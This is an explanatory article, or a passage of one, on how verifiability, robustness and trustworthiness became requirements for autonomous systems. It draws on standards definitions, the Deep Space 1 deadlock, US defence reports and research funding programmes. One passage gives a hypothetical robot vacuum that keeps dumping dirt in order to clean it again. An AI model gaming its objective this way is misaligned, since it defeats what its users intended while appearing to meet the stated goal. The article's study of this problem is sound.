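# Verifiability, robustness and trustworthiness as design requirements for autonomous systems

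## What do verifiability, robustness and trustworthiness mean when applied to a machine that acts on its own?

Funders, lawmakers and regulators now ask for autonomous systems to be verifiable, robust and trustworthy. An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions for some period without a human directing or approving each one. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery drones, warehouse robots and software agents that write code. Roughly, a system is verifiable if people can check whether it does what it should, robust if it keeps working acceptably in conditions its designers didn't plan for, and trustworthy if it deserves to be relied on. Engineers, standards bodies and philosophers use all these words somewhat differently, so a machine can meet one definition of a word but not another.

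### Degrees of autonomy

Most machines called autonomous still depend on a human for something, and several scales describe how much. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts that Sheridan and Verplank devised the oldest scale in common use for remote-controlled undersea work. That scale has ten levels, and the machine runs without human supervision only at the top one. Carmakers use six levels, numbered 0 to 5, with Levels 3 to 5 ranging from a system that takes over in traffic jams to hands-free driving in all conditions. The carmakers' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* defines a level by the role the design gives the human, regardless of what the human actually does, so someone who ignores the road while using Level 1 cruise control is still the driver. For software agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes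 five levels named after the user's remaining role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer.

These scales matter because a system with more autonomy needs more evidence. *ARC* (2026), a compliance scheme for robots, has levels from A0 (remote-controlled) to A5 (open autonomy, with no supervision and no fixed limits). It offers no route to compliance at A5, on the ground that nobody yet has evidence that could support one.

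*Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) has a much stricter definition, under which a system is autonomous only if it can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside control or oversight. A robot taxi that drives all day with nobody on board, but cannot change its goal or domain, is only automated in this sense. Almost nothing that regulators call autonomous would qualify, and the looser engineering sense given at the start is the one in general use.

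### Verification, validation, assurance and certification

Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. For example, the specification of a passenger lift might require the doors to reopen within one second when something blocks them. A technician verifies this by putting a wooden block in the doorway and timing the doors.

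Validation means showing that the specification, once met, gives people what they need. The same doors might pass every timed test and still close too early for hospital porters who need twenty seconds to push a bed through. Watching the porters at work is validation, and here it reveals a fault in the specification. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which reproduces ISO/IEC technical report 24028 unchanged, describes verification as confirming that "the system was built right" and validation as confirming that "the right system was built".

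Assurance is confidence that a system has the properties it needs, together with the evidence and argument that justify that confidence. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) uses the word this way. The lift maker's assurance case is a file of door tests, cable calculations and maintenance plans, with an argument from them that the lift is safe to ride in. Engineers usually call an assurance case about safety a safety case. Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that a product meets set requirements. An inspector certifies the lift by reading the file, examining the lift and signing the paper that lets the owner carry passengers.

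Verification can take the form of testing, inspection or proof. Formal verification is mathematical proof, usually checked by computer, that a model of the system satisfies a stated property. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) points out that all of these methods need a specification to check against, and that autonomous systems often lack a good one. Its example is Rule 163 of the British Highway Code, which tells an overtaking driver to move back to the left as soon as possible "but do not cut in". Human drivers learn the special cases of such rules from instructors, but the rule itself contains nothing a computer can measure.

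Learned components make this harder. These are parts of the system, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from written rules. Engineers train a network to find pedestrians because nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a pedestrian looks like, but this also means they have no full specification to verify the network against. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), another reprinted ISO/IEC report, warns that a vague specification undermines even the definition of a tolerable level of safety. Testers may also struggle to tell whether the system passed a given test, which they call the oracle problem.

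A system is verifiable if it is built and specified so that verification is possible, so verifiability depends on the wording of the requirement as much as on the machine.

### Robustness and trustworthiness in three documents

Three documents supply most of the formal definitions. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) organises its vocabulary around dependability, the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. The other two are the ISO/IEC vocabulary and the technical report already mentioned. Their entries appear side by side in *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the committee responsible for AI standards.

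| Document | Robustness | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Avižienis and colleagues, 2004 | "dependability with respect to external faults" | Essentially equivalent to dependability, "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted" |
| ISO/IEC 22989, 2022, in the matrix of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | "ability of a system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances" | "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way" |
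| ISO/IEC TR 24028, 2020, in the edition of the Bureau of Indian Standards | No formal entry; the text describes an "ultimate ability" to keep up performance under any circumstances, which takes in reliability and resilience | The same as in ISO/IEC 22989 |

The documents define robustness differently. The 2004 definition is dependability despite external faults, which come from outside the system's boundary, such as a gust of wind, a lost satellite signal or a vandal. Since dependability already includes an acceptable failure rate, an engineer who adopts this definition has to say which external faults count and how much failure is tolerable. The phrase "under any circumstances" specifies neither. No machine performs equally well in light rain and underwater, and no tester can try every circumstance, so every product would fail such a requirement or nobody would enforce it. Avižienis and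 colleagues note that faults are unavoidable, so no system is ever totally reliable or safe, and all such attributes should be understood as probabilities. A usable definition is therefore that a robust system performs acceptably when inputs or conditions differ from those its designers planned for, with a statement of what may differ and by how much.

Resilience is also worth treating separately, although the technical report includes it in robustness. It means recovering or adapting after a disturbance has already degraded the system. For example, a drone is robust to a gust if it holds its course, and resilient if it tumbles but then rights itself.

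The ISO/IEC definition of trustworthiness includes verifiability. A system that met everybody's expectations for years, but in a way that nobody could check, would not be trustworthy under this definition. The wording is deliberate, and an advisory group of ISO/IEC JTC 1, the bodies' joint committee for information technology, proposed it as the common definition for all the committee's work. Robustness is linked to trustworthiness more loosely. It is missing from the twelve example characteristics in a note to the definition, which include reliability, safety, privacy and accountability. But the technical report lists robustness, along with reliability and resilience, as a way of assessing a system's ability, which it counts among the crucial components of trustworthiness. The three requirements are therefore not independent, and a system that seriously lacks robustness will usually not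 be trustworthy either.

The definition also leaves open whose expectations count. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators and bystanders expect different things, and a public that expects little is easy to satisfy. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by judging a system against a set of appropriate standards, and sorts the relevant qualities into eight categories. Abeywickrama and colleagues worked in a British research programme that split trustworthiness into six parts. The technical report explicitly leaves out how to set levels of trustworthiness.

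### Trust, trustworthiness and the philosophers' objection

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system. Trustworthiness means that the system and its makers deserve that reliance. People can trust a system more or less than it deserves. A driver who reads messages while a cruise control steers trusts it too much, and a pedestrian who crosses the street to avoid a safe robot trusts it too little. Abeywickrama and colleagues therefore want autonomous systems to be both safe and seen to be safe, which are separate engineering problems. Psychologists can measure trust, but a high score on their scales is not evidence that the system is trustworthy.

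Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting machines. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trusting someone means relying on their good will rather than on their dependable habits. Russell Hardin added that a person who trusts another must believe that the other has the right motives and has taken their interests into account. Machines have no good will or motives, so people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it, as *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) argues. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, dismissed the term "trustworthy AI" as conceptual nonsense and the group's guidelines as ethics washing. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reviews this dispute.

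*The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) summarises an argument by Mark Ryan that illustrates the objection. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff properly only because he fears the social consequences of mistreating them. They can rely on him, but they would be wrong to call him trustworthy. Ryan says that if trust were only prediction from past behaviour, nothing would distinguish it from reliance.

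Some defenders of the term adapt philosophical theories of trust to machines, and others hold that trust in a machine is different from trust in a person. Engineers can reply more briefly that their definition of trust doesn't involve good will. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence". The acceptance may be unthinking or even unwilling, as with a patient whose hospital owns only one make of infusion pump. By this definition the patient trusts the pump, and the remaining question is whether the pump's record and design justify that trust. The makers' motives can still matter, since ISO and IEC apply the word trustworthiness to organisations as well as products, and a company can have bad motives.

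An engineer can therefore accept what the philosophers say about trust between people and still keep the requirement. But the employer in Ryan's example behaves well only as long as the conditions that produce his good conduct last, and his record alone doesn't show this. The same can be true of learned components. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest images that scored well by using irrelevant features of the images instead of signs of the disease. Such a system looks reliable until it is given images without those features. To judge whether to rely on it, people need to know something about why it has performed well.

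### From requirement to evidence

Showing that a system meets a requirement takes a metric (something to measure), a threshold (the value that separates passing from failing), and evidence that the system is on the right side of the threshold. For the lift doors, the requirement is that they do not trap people, the metric is the time they take to reopen, the threshold is one second, and the evidence is the technician's log.

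A requirement can be hard to verify because it lacks a metric, an achievable threshold or a developed method of assessment. "Do not cut in" has no metric until somebody chooses one, perhaps the gap left in front of the overtaken car. "Maintain performance under any circumstances" has no threshold that a real machine could meet. According to Chance and colleagues, methods for checking that a system performs its functions correctly are relatively mature, but the methods and metrics for assessing qualities such as fairness and beneficence still need developing.

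Evidence is also specific to a place and use. In the 2004 taxonomy, a dependability specification has to give the acceptable frequency and severity of failures for stated classes of faults and a stated environment. *ARC* applies a similar rule to robots, under which evidence from a controlled factory does not transfer to a hospital or care home, and evidence from those settings does not transfer to a private household.

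### A delivery robot

One example is a robot that carries parcels along city pavements at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, with nobody steering it. The only safety rule in its specification is that it must never come within 0.5 metres of a person while moving. A learned component detects people in the camera images, and conventional software applies the brakes.

The rule already has a metric and a threshold, but the designers must define its terms before they can verify it. They must decide whether the distance is measured only to a person's body or also to the pushchair or white cane in front of it, and at what speed the robot counts as moving. To account for a runner who comes round a corner too fast for any robot to brake in time, they must write down an assumption about how fast people approach. Any proof or test then holds only where that assumption does. No number of uneventful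 trips can establish "never", so the designers can either try to prove the rule from their assumptions or replace "never" with a rate of breaches low enough to accept.

To call the robot robust, the designers would have to list what may vary, including rain, low sun, darkness, wet leaves and worn brakes. The list should also cover people whose shapes were rare in the training images, such as wheelchair users or children in costume, and deliberate interference. Researchers have made image-recognition systems fail with stickers placed on objects. For each item, the designers need to set a range and decide what performance is acceptable within it. Slowing to a crawl in heavy rain might be fine. They also have to notice when a change to the robot invalidates their evidence. If the operator raises the speed to make more deliveries, tests showing that the robot stops safely at 1.5 metres per second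 may no longer apply.

Trustworthiness includes all of this and more. A delivery robot that never leaves the depot would pass verification against the distance rule but fail validation, because it delivers nothing. Pedestrians expect the robot not to block the kerb or store video of their faces, and customers expect it to deliver their parcels. The city council that licenses it expects to see the test results and the assumptions behind them, to hear about near misses, and to know who is accountable for an injury. Some of these expectations have an obvious metric, while others would need a new one.

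## How did these properties become requirements for autonomous systems?

The three requirements arose at different times. Spacecraft engineers, military planners and AI researchers each had a different problem with machines that choose their own actions, and each problem led to a new requirement.

### A deadlock on Deep Space 1

In May 1999 NASA handed control of Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology, to a program called the Remote Agent. Ground controllers normally send a spacecraft detailed sequences of commands, but they gave the Remote Agent goals, and it planned and carried out its own activities and diagnosed faults. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe this as the first operational use of artificial intelligence in space flight in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*.

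The Remote Agent was hard to test because it had to respond sensibly to a wide range of situations. The most realistic test equipment was also heavily booked and ran no faster than real time, so a single run could take days. The team therefore tested variations on the expected scenarios, mostly on simpler simulators, and fixed between 100 and 200 bugs in 18 months.

In 1997 Havelund and colleagues also applied model checking, a kind of formal verification, to the Executive, the part of the Remote Agent that carries out plans. A model checker is a program that works through every possible order of events in a simplified model of the software and reports any order that breaks a stated property. Preparing the model took about twelve person-weeks because the researchers had to translate the relevant code by hand. The checks typically ran in under 20 seconds and revealed five errors. One only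 wasted effort. The other four could occur when tasks running at the same time interrupted each other at an unlucky moment, and the developers acknowledged that testing would probably not have found them.

One of the four errors was in a background process that watched for changes aboard the spacecraft. After each round of checks, the process compared a running count of events with the count from its previous round. If the two matched, it went to sleep until the next event. But if an event arrived between the comparison and going to sleep, the process would miss it. The researchers suggested making the comparison and the wait a single step that no other task could interrupt.

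The Remote Agent took control on Monday 17 May 1999. It had met 70 percent of its objectives when controllers noticed on Tuesday morning that it had failed to carry out a command. Two of its tasks were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. One task had missed a signal that arrived after it checked for the signal but before it went to sleep, the same pattern as in the 1997 error. More than 300 hours of system-level testing on the ground had not exposed the fault, because it depended on the precise timing of tasks, which testers do not control. Engineers found the cause that afternoon, and the Remote Agent met its remaining objectives in a six-hour run on Friday. The engineers also wrote a patch, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough and the fault was very unlikely to recur.

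The 1997 check missed this fault for two reasons. It covered only part of the Executive, since its purpose was to try out model checking, not to approve the Remote Agent for flight. Programmers also wrote the faulty code after the check had finished. Even an exhaustive check applies only to the code it covered, so engineers have to verify a system again whenever they change it.

After the flight, the researchers tested whether model checking could have caught the fault. Over one weekend, one group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. A second group, which did not know where the suspected error was, modelled those lines and found the deadlock by Sunday morning. The result is a little less impressive because the researchers already knew that a fault existed and roughly which components it involved, and members of both groups recognised the pattern from 1997.

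NASA protected against undiscovered errors by letting ground controllers or the probe's own fault protection switch the Remote Agent off with a single command, a much simpler safeguard than any proof.

### Too many situations to test

Werner Dahm, the chief scientist of the US Air Force, set out research priorities for the next two decades in the *Report on Technology Horizons* (2010). Dahm wanted far greater use of autonomous systems, partly to cut personnel costs, and argued that the main obstacle was certification.

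A highly autonomous system can receive so many combinations of inputs that engineers cannot test "more than an insignificantly small fraction" of them. A system with 50 yes-or-no inputs has about a million billion possible combinations, and testing a million of them every second would take almost 36 years. Ten more inputs would stretch that to more than 36,000 years, and a camera image has vastly more possible values than 60 yes-or-no inputs have combinations. Dahm concluded that engineers could already build highly autonomous systems, but that without new methods of verification and validation nobody could certify more than relatively low levels of autonomy.

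Dahm also worried that an adversary that did not care about certification could field more autonomous systems than the Air Force, and sooner. He thought a solution might take a decade or more, and asked the Air Force to lead the research into what the report calls "certifiable trust in autonomy". With this kind of trust, people would rely on a machine because it had passed suitable verification checks.

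### Systems that skipped the tests

By this time the US armed forces were already using unmanned aircraft and ground robots in Iraq and Afghanistan. According to the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), none of the unmanned autonomous systems had formally completed operational testing before release to the field. The board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, explained that troops urgently needed robots to deal with roadside bombs and aircraft that could watch an area for longer than a pilot can stay in a cockpit. The Defense Department therefore sent them prototypes, and fielded autonomy "by-passed the formal test process".

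Robots let soldiers find and disarm bombs from a distance, and direct links between unmanned aircraft and ground troops saved lives. But many troops first learned to use the machines in combat, and spare parts were often unavailable. Many designs were also brittle, meaning they worked poorly when used in ways their designers had not expected, and the armed services added staff to compensate. The Air Force called staffing its unmanned aircraft its most critical personnel problem. The board also linked new kinds of failure in more autonomous systems to deaths from friendly fire.

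The lack of verification did not stop the Defense Department from fielding these systems, so it may never have been the main obstacle. The board, whose evidence runs to October 2011, reported that even proven functions, such as automatic landing or automatic return to base after a loss of communications, were underused. It blamed poor design, weak coordination of research between the services, rushed deployment and operators' lack of trust. Better verification might have improved operators' trust, but it would not have helped much with the other problems.

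The wartime machines, however, all had human supervisors. An operator who can take over makes up for much missing evidence, so this experience doesn't show whether commanders would have accepted unverified machines that had to act alone, the kind Dahm's argument mainly concerns. The board itself agreed that existing test methods did not suit such machines. Test range staff usually scripted a vehicle's path in advance and often aborted the test if the vehicle left that path, sometimes wrecking it. But an autonomous vehicle is supposed to change its path when circumstances change.

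Verification was probably a bottleneck for machines meant to act alone, whereas the Defense Department could waive the tests for supervised machines when it needed them badly enough. In a 2016 study, the Defense Science Board called for both building trust in autonomous systems and improving their trustworthiness.

### The missing tools in 2015

A Defense Department working group built on both the Air Force's argument and the board's finding. In the Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015), the group described four challenges in testing autonomous systems:

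- The number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of conditions, which engineers call state-space explosion.
- The environment is unpredictable, partly because it contains people and machines that react to what the system does.
- Systems that interact can produce behaviour that nobody intended, known as emergent behaviour.
- Operators have to understand and trust a machine that testers can no longer put through every situation it will meet.

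The group then listed six gaps in the Department's methods, and five research goals. The table lists each gap with the goal that comes closest to filling it.

| Gap | Closest goal |
|---|---|
| No clear, verifiable requirements or agreed metrics | 1. Tools that turn requirements into precise, testable statements |
| No standard way to model and design autonomous systems | 2. Design methods that produce evidence at every stage |
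| Test ranges and staff unprepared for systems that learn | 3. Methods for accumulating results from simulations, trials and field tests |
| Reliance on human operators to make up for brittleness | 4. Monitoring and recovery while the system runs |
| No verification of systems in use | 4. Monitoring and recovery while the system runs |
| Little reuse of evidence | 5. Assurance cases with reusable parts |

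The first gap is the most serious. The working group found that people who wrote requirements for autonomous systems did nothing to ensure that anyone could verify those requirements. There were no agreed metrics for comparing a system with a human operator or for how much risk was acceptable. Without these, testers cannot determine whether a system is good enough, however many tests they run. Dahm had emphasised the shortage of feasible tests, and the working group found that criteria for passing them were also lacking.

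Goal 4 answers Dahm's argument most directly. If engineers cannot check every state beforehand, they can add a simpler, checked monitor that watches the complex software in use and switches to a safe fallback when a limit is near. This is called run-time assurance. It resembles the Remote Agent's off switch but is more refined, and the Air Force's own laboratory had published a study of it in 2013. The working group conceded that fielding a system without exhaustive testing might sound disconcerting, but pointed out that conventional software isn't tested exhaustively either. Certifiers accept it after a series of checks that raise their confidence in it. The number of possible states therefore cannot fully explain why autonomy was so hard to certify. Conventional software is also easier to certify because engineers can usually say what it should do in a given case and can read the code that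 does it.

Goals 2 and 5 also anticipated later methods. Goal 2 was to make designs "correct by construction" where possible, by building proof into the design process. Progress has been uneven, partly because most formal methods need a model of the system, while most AI methods aim to do without one (*Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, a 2022 survey). Goal 5 drew on the safety case, which European engineers had already used for more than a decade in nuclear power and transport.

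The working group also defined robustness as the opposite of brittleness, which it described as software's inability to cope with errors or new situations. The definition fits the wartime complaint about machines that needed extra staff whenever conditions changed. But it doesn't specify which new situations count, so it has the same weakness as the ISO/IEC phrase "under any circumstances".

### When learned components took over perception

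Programmers wrote the Remote Agent's code by hand, so people could read it. A deadlock is also a fault in any program, so a model checker can look for one without a detailed specification. Neural networks have neither advantage. In 2012 a neural network won the annual ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and developers of driverless cars and drones increasingly used such networks to interpret camera images. When a network mistakes a cyclist for a signpost, there is no faulty line of code to correct and no full specification to check the answer against. Researchers also found that they could make a network fail by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice.

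The problem soon reached a wider public. In January 2015 more than 70 researchers signed an open letter calling for work on robust and beneficial AI, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk also signed, and the total later passed 8,000. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) sets out the research agenda behind the letter. It uses "robust" more broadly than the standards bodies do, to describe AI that reliably does what people want, and divides the research into four areas. Two of these, verification and validity, correspond to verification and validation. The third, security, means preventing unauthorised people from manipulating the system. The fourth, control, means keeping the ability to correct a system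 after it starts operating, or in the paper's words, "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

Russell and colleagues also gave the general form of a proof about an autonomous system: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. A system with a valid proof can still go wrong if φ is false in the real world, as when a runner approaches the delivery robot faster than its designers assumed. It can also go wrong if ψ is the wrong requirement. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible could keep emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. Verification cannot rule out this second failure, because nobody has a formal definition of desirable behaviour to check ψ against.

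Learning adds to the difficulty. Most mathematical guarantees for learning systems depended on training examples being independent and coming from the same source as the cases the system would meet later. Street driving does not meet these conditions. Russell and colleagues noted that even when the conditions hold, a meaningful guarantee could require a prohibitively large number of examples.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, worked through the same difficulty from the point of view of formal verification. A verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove, and they argued that AI makes all three hard to write:

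- Engineers traditionally model an unknown environment by letting it do anything within loose limits. For a car in rush-hour traffic, this includes so many impossible events that the verifier produces too many false alarms to be useful.
- A neural network trained on millions of examples is hard to model even if it stops learning, and harder if it continues.
- Learned perception has no full specification to supply the property.

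Because that property was missing, they specified the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead. A rule that a car must keep a minimum distance from every object while moving is easy to write and doesn't mention the network. The delivery robot's half-metre rule is another example. They also wanted the system to monitor, while running, the assumptions on which its proof depends. The toolkit *VERIFAI* (2019) applies the whole-system approach by analysing learned perception as part of a complete control loop, against a requirement on the whole system. However, a car that fails to detect a pedestrian also can't detect that it has come too close, so engineers need some independent way to measure the distance.

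### Assurance after deployment

By the end of the 2010s, trustworthiness had become a common name for the goal. The European Commission's expert group published its ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI in 2019. Seshia and colleagues' *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* appeared in a computing magazine in 2022 with a subtitle about making AI "more trustworthy". In the United States, DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, funded a programme called Assured Autonomy.

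Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, reported on a separate series of three workshops for universities, companies and government agencies. Ten years after Dahm's report, they still described the lack of clear requirements as a significant bottleneck for verification. They also thought that engineers could no longer just design a system, verify it and then deploy it. A system that learns in use keeps changing, and so do its surroundings, so the assumptions behind the verification may no longer hold. The Remote Agent's deadlock, in code that programmers wrote after the check, was an early and simple case of this problem. Topcu and colleagues wanted engineers to verify provisionally and to keep checking their assumptions and revising the design.

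Topcu and colleagues also expected different parts of a machine to need different kinds of evidence. Engineers might prove that the control software is correct, but could use only statistical methods to check a neural network that interprets images. Engineers would have to combine the proof with the statistics to draw any conclusion about the whole machine, and Topcu and colleagues listed this as a subject for research.

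Certification also poses a dilemma, because nobody can deploy autonomous systems at scale without proper assurance, but complete assurance requires evidence from deployment at scale. Topcu and colleagues suggested that regulators could resolve this by taking calculated risks. They also wrote that "no good can come from autonomy without proper assurance", which is hard to reconcile with the barely tested robots that kept soldiers away from bombs. In Iraq and Afghanistan the armed services deployed first and learned from experience, and the Defense Science Board later had to recommend that they set up a common system for collecting what operators had learned. Regulators who want to take calculated risks would need such a system from the start, along with a stated limit on how much risk they will accept.

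## What do research funders ask for when they ask for these properties?

In 2015 a US Defense Department working group reported that testers of autonomous systems had no clear, verifiable requirements or agreed metrics. Public funders in the United States, Britain and the European Union have since paid for large research programmes on the subject. Four of these programmes used similar words, but their funders wanted different things and judged the results differently.

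| Programme | What the funder asked for | Money | What researchers produced | How the funder judged success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assured Autonomy (DARPA, United States, announced 2017) | "Continual assurance" of machines with learned components | No total in DARPA's programme description | Tools for design, proof and monitoring | Demonstrations on vehicles |
| Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (UKRI, Britain) | Systems that society can trust and use | £33 million | Notations for verification, a list of specification problems, policy advice | Mix of disciplines, citations and use in policy, across the whole parent fund |
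| "Verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency for Trustworthy AI" (Horizon Europe, 2021) | "Guaranteed/verifiable" performance, within one of five research areas | No figure in the call text | Projects with their own methods and test cases | Indicators that each project chose, and technical maturity |
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA, Britain, from 2024) | At first, proven limits on the probability of harm; since 2026, mainly proofs about security software | £59 million | Mathematical theory, with verification tools and eight cybersecurity projects under way | Since 2026, the quality of the specification and proof, and attacks by an independent team |

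### Assurance that continues in operation

Safety standards for military machines assumed that a human operator was in control and that the system stopped learning once it entered service. Machines with learned components can break both assumptions, so DARPA asked for continual assurance. As its programme description defines the term, engineers provisionally assure a system's safety and correct functioning at design time, then monitor, update and evaluate that assurance while the system operates.

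Before launch, the delivery robot's designers might argue that it always stops in time, provided its brakes meet a certain standard. In service, software would record its actual stopping distances. If worn brakes lengthened them, the argument would no longer hold, and the robot would have to slow down until somebody repaired it or produced a new argument.

DARPA defined a learned component as any component whose behaviour depends on knowledge that it acquires and updates by learning. This covers an image classifier trained on labelled examples, a steering policy learned by trial and error, and a learned model of how a vehicle moves. For the tests, DARPA gave priority to problems from military vehicles.

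Some teams built the tools, and others supplied vehicles to test them on. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the first 18 months of work, in which the teams demonstrated tools on land, under water and on an aircraft taxiing along an airfield.

HRL Laboratories, a research company, worked with the US Army on a light off-road vehicle. Its toolkit analysed neural networks mathematically to find circumstances in which they would cause a failure, and the researchers confirmed in simulation that those circumstances led to unsafe behaviour. On the real vehicle, a learned component sorted laser measurements into ground and everything else, so that the vehicle could steer around obstacles. HRL proved some mathematical properties of this component. It also developed a direct form of continual assurance, a monitor that measured how far the system had departed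 from the mathematical model behind the proofs.

Vanderbilt University built ALC, a set of connected tools for designing a system with learned components, collecting its data, and training, evaluating and verifying those components. Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania worked with the defence company Northrop Grumman on an undersea vehicle that had to inspect equipment on the seabed without a map. DARPA reported that learning cut the time and energy the mission needed and combined several missions into one. These performance gains don't show how much confidence to have in the vehicle's safety.

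The aviation company Collins Aerospace worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota on formal contracts between components. A contract states what a component may assume about its inputs and what it must deliver. Engineers can check that the contracts together make the whole machine safe, even if they can't fully analyse the neural network inside one component. A run-time monitor intervenes when that network malfunctions. The team also worked on assurance cases that a computer can check, covering design and operation.

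Teams at Boeing, Northrop Grumman and an Army vehicle centre led the evaluations. These were more demanding than a laboratory benchmark because the tools had to work with sensors, motors and other software. But DARPA's account does not report the number of trials or the rate of missed hazards or false alarms. A successful demonstration shows that a method can work, but estimating how often it works takes many more trials. Sandeep Neema, the programme's manager, said important work remained before anyone could deploy the technology. He left improved coverage of hazards and robustness to environmental changes for the second phase.

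### Six nodes, none for robustness

UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, based its Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme on the argument that people must trust autonomous systems before society can benefit from them. To earn this trust, the systems must do what people expect, and their makers must design and test them to be reliable and appropriate in their legal, ethical and social context. This request is broader than DARPA's, and much of it has no obvious test. For example, engineers have no instrument to measure whether a robot's behaviour is socially appropriate, as they do for whether it stops in time.

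UKRI funded a central hub and six research projects, called nodes, on functionality, governance and regulation, resilience, trust, verifiability and security. Robustness had no node, although robustness problems arise in several of these areas. For example, a drone meeting stronger winds than it trained in is a functionality problem, and a sticker that fools a camera is a security problem. The division made sense for research, but no node was specifically responsible for working out how much variation a system should withstand.

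Researchers from across the programme held a workshop in September 2021 on how to write specifications for trustworthy systems. The resulting paper, *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* by Abeywickrama and colleagues, lists ten unsolved problems. Six come from the nodes' subjects, and the other four cut across the programme or concern change over time.

Several of the problems concern facts so obvious to people that nobody writes them down. Suppose engineers specify that a warehouse robot must never hit a wall, and ask a program to build a controller that obeys this rule. The program will report that no such controller exists, because it allows for walls that move and hit the robot. The engineers have to add the assumption that walls stay still. Completing a specification can also make it much harder to handle. Researchers who verified an infusion pump got a false result because their specification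 was incomplete, and the corrected version was far more complex.

Other problems arise because people want things that conflict. In a market square full of pedestrians, the safest choice for a driverless car is to wait until the way ahead is completely clear, which may take hours. Creeping forward gets the car through sooner but with more risk. A usable specification has to state how much risk is acceptable to make progress. Fairness also has several definitions, and a system may be unable to satisfy them all at once.

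Swarms of robots raise a different difficulty, because engineers can specify each robot in the usual way but the behaviour that matters emerges from the interactions between robots. Systems that adapt in use also fit poorly with existing standards, so Abeywickrama and colleagues called for certification that continues while the system runs, which is similar to what DARPA wanted.

The paper is useful mainly as a diagnosis. It gives no metric for trustworthiness and deliberately postpones formalising specifications until people better understand what trustworthiness requires. This order is reasonable, since a precise formula for the wrong requirement would be worse than none. It also means the programme's best-known statement about specification is a list of open questions.

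The verifiability node worked on more formal tools. According to the University of York's *Trustworthy Autonomous System*, Mohammad Mousavi, Ana Cavalcanti and Jim Woodcock led the node, which had £3 million in funding. York's contribution was to define and formalise notations that give engineers a unified way to verify many kinds of property with many techniques.

The delivery robot shows why this is needed. Engineers might describe its route-planning software as a set of states, its brakes with equations, and its pedestrian detector with probabilities. Each description has its own checking tools, but the half-metre rule depends on all three parts. A shared notation would let engineers analyse how the parts affect one another. Abeywickrama and colleagues call this kind of connection a key challenge in specifying for verifiability, along with design principles that make systems easier to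 check. Such notations help people state and check a requirement, but they don't measure how verifiable a system is or supply a missing threshold.

### What the British evaluation measured

The £33 million came from UKRI's Strategic Priorities Fund, which spent £831 million on 34 programmes on subjects including clean air, modern slavery and autonomous systems. Rosemberg, Brown and Yordanova (2026) assessed the fund as a whole in *Final Evaluation of the UKRI Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF)*. They consulted more than 280 people for the final stage, and their colleagues analysed 4,277 papers.

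| Measure | Papers from the fund | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of disciplines among authors (world average = 1) | 1.35 | 1.10 for all UKRI papers |
| Citations, adjusted for field | 1.65 | 1.34 for all UK papers |
| Share of papers cited in policy documents (UK average = 1) | 1.71 | 1.20 for all UKRI papers |

The evaluators chose these measures because the fund's stated aims were to respond quickly to new priorities, bring disciplines together and address government needs. The figures suggest the fund did reasonably well on the last two, but some of the difference may come from the researchers it attracted, since 44 percent of them already had a record of highly multidisciplinary papers. The mix of disciplines matters for autonomous systems too, because engineers alone can't decide what counts as appropriate behaviour in a market square.

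None of these measures shows that a robot is safe or that a verification method works. A paper with a sound method for checking a pedestrian detector could receive as many citations as one with a mistake in its proof. Policy documents may also cite a paper because it describes a problem well. To test assurance methods, researchers could instead plant known faults in a system and count how many each method finds, or ask independent assessors whether the evidence is good enough to approve a product.

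The figures also cover all 34 programmes together, so they don't separate out the research on autonomous systems. The evaluation reports only one specific result for the programme: information from its hub informed the Department for Transport's 2025 action plan on AI, which is evidence that officials found the research useful. Rosemberg and colleagues found no empirical evidence of wider social effects, though they noted that effects may take years to appear and that some programmes were still running.

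Evaluators of other programmes in the fund did try to estimate economic benefits. Based on a survey of people involved, one £31 million programme on the security of connected devices might generate between £0.7 billion and £4.4 billion. Even this estimate doesn't measure whether the devices have become more secure.

### Robustness in the title

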